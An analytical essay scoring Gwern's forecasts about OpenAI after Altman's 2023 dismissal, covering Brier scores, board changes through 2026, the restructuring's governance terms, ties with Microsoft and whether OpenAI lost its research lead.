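
In October 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved its factory plans because of the cost and time involved, and was developing a chip with Broadcom and TSMC. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data-centre project worth up to $500 billion. Someone who takes "fab" literally could therefore mark the forecast false by the end of 2024, while someone who thinks Gwern meant Altman's general effort to secure his own chip supply would mark it true. Gwern left room for both readings because he gave no deadline and did not explain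 what would count as serious.

### The score

The Brier score is the average of the squared gaps in the table, so lower is better. Somebody who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Without the chip forecast, Gwern's squared gaps add up to 0.34, which gives a Brier score of about 0.057 over the other six forecasts.

This is better than he should have expected. If an event has probability *p*, a forecaster who says *p* will have an average squared gap of *p*(1 − *p*), which averages 0.16 across these six forecasts. His probabilities implied that about 4.7 of the six would go the way he favoured, and all six did. If the events were independent, the chance of that was 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.75, or about 22%. The last 0.75 is the chance he gave Microsoft of *not* getting a vote. He may have been slightly too cautious, but six forecasts are too few to show it, because a result this good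 would happen about 22% of the time even if his probabilities were exactly right.

Adding the chip forecast gives a score of about 0.058 if the forecast was true and 0.129 if it was false. The interpretation of one vague phrase can therefore more than double the score, though even the worse figure is well below 0.25.

The events were not really independent. If Altman had lost the power struggle, he would probably have got neither the chief executive's job nor the board seat, and Sutskever might have stayed. Gwern's forecasts largely rested on one judgment, that Altman had won. This dependence makes the chance of all six being right higher than 22%, though it could not exceed 60%, the lowest of the six probabilities.

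He also made the board forecast about a day before the announcement, after the Times had reported that the new board was apparently settled. The forecast still made his score worse, because he gave only 60% to something that happened. It accounts for nearly half of the 0.34, and without it the average falls to 0.036.

A strict judge might exclude the Sutskever forecast because it was arguably already true, and the forecast about the report because there may never have been a report. The remaining four, again excluding the chips forecast, average about 0.077.

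Comparing the forecasts with 50% is too easy a test, though, because nobody who followed OpenAI would have given even odds on everything. Three of the six outcomes required no change: Altman kept his job, OpenAI kept its internal investigation private, and Microsoft did not get a vote. Sutskever had already been sidelined, and the Times had already reported much of the news about the board. The forecast of Murati's departure is the most impressive success, because she still held one of the top jobs at OpenAI and did not leave for more than six months.

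## Gwern's longer-range expectations for OpenAI

In the comment with the seven forecasts, Gwern also said he expected Altman to use his victory to gradually fill the board with loyalists and to try to make OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. In June 2024, Gwern raised the possibility that OpenAI had lost too many of its best researchers and would slowly lose its lead. He gave no probabilities or deadlines, but enough has happened since to test most of these ideas.

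### How many votes Altman would need

Altman lost his job in November 2023 because one ally changed sides, and Gwern expected him to make sure this could not happen again. The new board would probably include some "weak uncommitted token outsiders", but loyalists would gradually replace them until Altman had a majority that could survive one defection, and preferably two.

The March 2024 board had seven members, so a majority was four votes. Altman would have needed five loyal votes, including his own, to keep a majority after one defection, and six to keep it after two. On a board of *n* directors, a majority is half of *n*, rounded down, plus one, and he needs one more vote for each defection he wants to survive. If *n* is even, he can block his own dismissal with one vote fewer, because a tie removes nobody.

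| Date | Change | Stated reason | Directors | Loyal votes to survive one defection | To survive two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Altman and three others join the interim directors | End of the WilmerHale review | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins | Experience in cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter joins | Expertise in AI safety | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi joins | Experience in finance and infrastructure | 10 | 7 | 8 |
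| By October 2025 | Fidji Simo leaves | None given, but she had taken a job in OpenAI's management | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| November 2025 | Larry Summers leaves | Withdrawal from public commitments | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| July 2026 | David Vélez and Robin Vince join | Experience of running large financial companies | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | Expertise in AI alignment and government experience | 11 | 7 | 8 |

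Nakasone is a retired general who led the US National Security Agency, and Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Ogunlesi heads an infrastructure investment firm. Xinhua's *Adebayo Ogunlesi joins OpenAI's Board of Directors* (2025) quoted OpenAI praising his knowledge of corporate finance, which is useful to a company that needs enormous sums for data centres.

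Gwern had suspected Simo of hidden ties to Altman because Instacart had gone through Y Combinator, the start-up programme Altman later led. This was weak evidence, since Instacart took part in 2012 and Simo became its chief executive only in 2021. But in May 2025 OpenAI announced that she would run its applications business and report to Altman. By October she was missing from the list of nine directors that Neowin published, so if she was loyal to Altman, her promotion had lost him a vote on the board.

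Summers resigned after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as Bloomberg's *Larry Summers Steps Down From OpenAI Board Over Epstein Ties* (2025) reported. In his resignation statement, quoted in Stieber's *Summers resigns from OpenAI board following release of Epstein emails* (2025), he said he was "excited about the potential of the company" and gave no sign of a quarrel with Altman.

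Vélez founded the digital bank Nubank, and Vince runs the American bank BNY. The OpenAI Foundation said both had used technology to reshape financial services. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) linked their arrival to a possible stock market listing in 2027.

### Who controls the company since 2025

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 changed what a majority on the charity's board can do. OpenAI's first plan, published in December 2024, would have ended the charity's control over the business, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to change the plan.

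The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the concessions OpenAI made. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, can stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

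The Foundation's board and the company's board have mostly the same members. Kolter and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board and attend the company's board meetings without a vote. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also required one sitting director besides Kolter to give up any seat on the company's board within a year. The company therefore has nine voting directors, or eight if someone has stepped down to meet that requirement. Either way, five votes make a majority.

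A majority of the company's board could normally dismiss the chief executive. Six of the eleven Foundation directors could also do it indirectly, by replacing the company's directors with people willing to vote for the dismissal. Kolter and Christiano, who know the most about AI safety, have a vote only on replacing the company's directors.

Shareholders gained some power too. Not For Private Gain found that shareholders can remove a company director with two-thirds of their votes, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to OpenAI. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, it would need about 90% of the other shares to pass, so it would fail if Microsoft also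 opposed it. Altman holds no shares, according to Inside Philanthropy, so he depends on the directors' support.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman in November 2023 is an obvious counterexample, but he was back within five days, which rather supports Weissman's view. The charity, now called the Foundation, also has money at stake, since it will have more to give away if the company succeeds. Taylor (2025) presented this as an advantage in *Built to benefit everyone*, but it also gives the directors a reason not to slow the company down.

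### Whether the new directors are loyalists

Gwern did not define "loyalist". A director who usually votes with Altman may simply think he runs the company well. A stricter definition would include only directors who would back him in a fight over his job or powers despite good evidence against him. Outsiders can recognise such directors only when there is a fight, and none has become public since 2023. OpenAI says the board approved the restructuring terms unanimously, but directors who had bargained hard over those terms might also have voted for them.

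There are some reasons to think Gwern was right. No director has publicly opposed Altman since his return. Filonov, summarising a watchdog project called The OpenAI Files, reported that some of the directors OpenAI calls independent had invested in companies that benefit from working with OpenAI. Under the California agreement, the company's board decides whether a relationship compromises a director's independence. But a director with such investments wants OpenAI to prosper, and would support Altman only as long as he seemed good for business.

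The board's membership fits the forecast less well. Gwern expected loyalists to replace the three women appointed in March 2024, but Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman are still on the board. D'Angelo also remains, although he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and would be an obvious person to remove first.

Even if all six directors who joined after March 2024 were loyalists, Altman would have seven of the eleven votes, just enough to survive one defection. Those six include Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that, on joining the board, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. The OpenAI Foundation called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are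 adequate. A year earlier, Not For Private Gain had asked for a new independent director with relevant expertise, and Christiano is close to that.

Without Christiano, Altman would have six votes, a majority he would lose if one member defected. Without Kolter as well, he would have five and would need two of Taylor, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman to reach seven. He may well have their support, but that would mean he had won over people who were already on the board, whereas Gwern expected him to replace them. The forecast has not come true as Gwern stated it, but it had no deadline, so it still could.

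### Dependence on Microsoft

Gwern's expectation about Microsoft has held up better. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier in the October 2025 agreement. OpenAI was already buying computing power elsewhere. In September 2025 it said its partnership with the software company Oracle was worth more than $300 billion over five years, and in November it signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI ended their exclusive arrangement and Microsoft was to stop sharing revenue with OpenAI, according to a Bloomberg article that helsinkiandrew (2026) posted on Hacker News.

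Microsoft also benefited from the October agreement, in which OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of its cloud services. The two companies are still closely tied, but OpenAI has several suppliers, so it would be in a much stronger position if one of them turned hostile.

Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. If OpenAI's staff threatened to leave again, as they did in 2023, Microsoft could again offer them jobs and might be able to use some of the methods they had developed. This time, several other large companies could also try to hire them.

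Gwern was right about the direction, but it was not hard to predict. OpenAI needed more computing power than any one supplier was likely to provide, and would probably have looked for other suppliers even if the board had not dismissed Altman. The contracts do not show that Altman was acting on a lesson from the crisis.

### "Is OpenAI OK?"

Sutskever's departure prompted the bleakest of the three expectations. In *Is OpenAI OK?* (June 2024), Gwern argued that OpenAI had once beaten richer rivals because its researchers had the taste to bet on making models bigger just as this began to work. Most of those researchers had since left. Anyone with enough money could now copy the method, so OpenAI could keep growing for years before it missed the next big idea.

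Gwern thought the loss of safety researchers would be especially damaging. They had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and made chatbots far more useful. In his view, a company that drove such people out was sacrificing its future progress.

OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team made this more believable. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never came close to getting this, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI had not explained how it would calculate the 20%, so it could have claimed that most of the allocation would come in the fourth year, but the team lasted less than a year. Its other leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May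 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Aaronson, who was on the team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that OpenAI then split it up.

Gwern had suspected since December 2023 that Sutskever was angry with Altman partly because of broken promises about computing power, and he treated Fortune's report as confirmation. The report confirms the shortage but does not show that the shortage influenced Sutskever's vote. Five of the sources said the problem became worse after the crisis.

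Gwern cited signs of decline including a lack of important new ideas, ChatGPT's bland prose, and models that could not count the letter "r" in "strawberry". He expected the most ambitious researchers to go to Anthropic, Sutskever's new company or other rivals. He argued that better financial results would prove nothing, because a declining company could report them too. He thought OpenAI was either fine and would keep outpacing everyone, or already dead without anyone realising it, like a victim of radiation poisoning, and he saw few possibilities in between.

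One reader suggested that the remaining work to reach AGI might be mostly engineering and data, in which case creativity would matter less. Gwern replied that OpenAI might get there by spending enough, but that a company with better ideas would probably get there first. He gave the example of Baidu, the Chinese search company. Its researchers published an early paper on how models improve with scale, but the company did not become a leader in the field.

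Researchers continued to leave OpenAI, and by October 2024 it had lost some who had played crucial roles in developing its technology, according to a Wired article reposted by Low (2024) in *OpenAI's Talent Drain Is Creating Opportunities For Competitors*. When Murati resigned in September 2024, Gwern wrote that he saw no need to revise his view. Anthropic's later rise seemed to support that view. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, nearly all insiders agreed in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, especially coding agents.

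But OpenAI did not miss the next big idea. In September 2024 it released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and in December it announced the stronger o3. OpenAI had begun this research before the crisis, so the models could have been the last products of the old team. Gwern was impressed. In January 2025 he wrote that the main value of such models was to produce training data for their successors, and that OpenAI might feel it had "broken out" from its rivals, but he did not think it had reached AGI or was about to.

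It is harder to give the old team credit for later models such as Astra. According to Сизов, OpenAI released Astra shortly before Christiano joined the board in September 2026. Inside Philanthropy reported that OpenAI had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, but by Gwern's argument, financial success is weak evidence about the quality of its research.

People also disagreed about whether Anthropic was ahead. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought that Anthropic's best internal models accelerated engineering more than OpenAI's did. A reader replied that, among the public models, OpenAI's were better at difficult engineering and mathematics, while Claude would run for longer without stopping, which helped with easier, repetitive tasks. These are only two people's impressions, but they suggest that OpenAI was still close to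 Anthropic.

Gwern was therefore right that OpenAI could lose its clear lead, and that Anthropic would benefit. He was probably wrong to think there were few outcomes between success and irreversible decline, because in 2026 OpenAI seems to have been still competitive but no longer clearly ahead. The essay also allows for a decline that stays hidden for years, so good results cannot quite refute the prediction of decline. But each competitive new model makes it harder to believe that OpenAI was already finished in June 2024.
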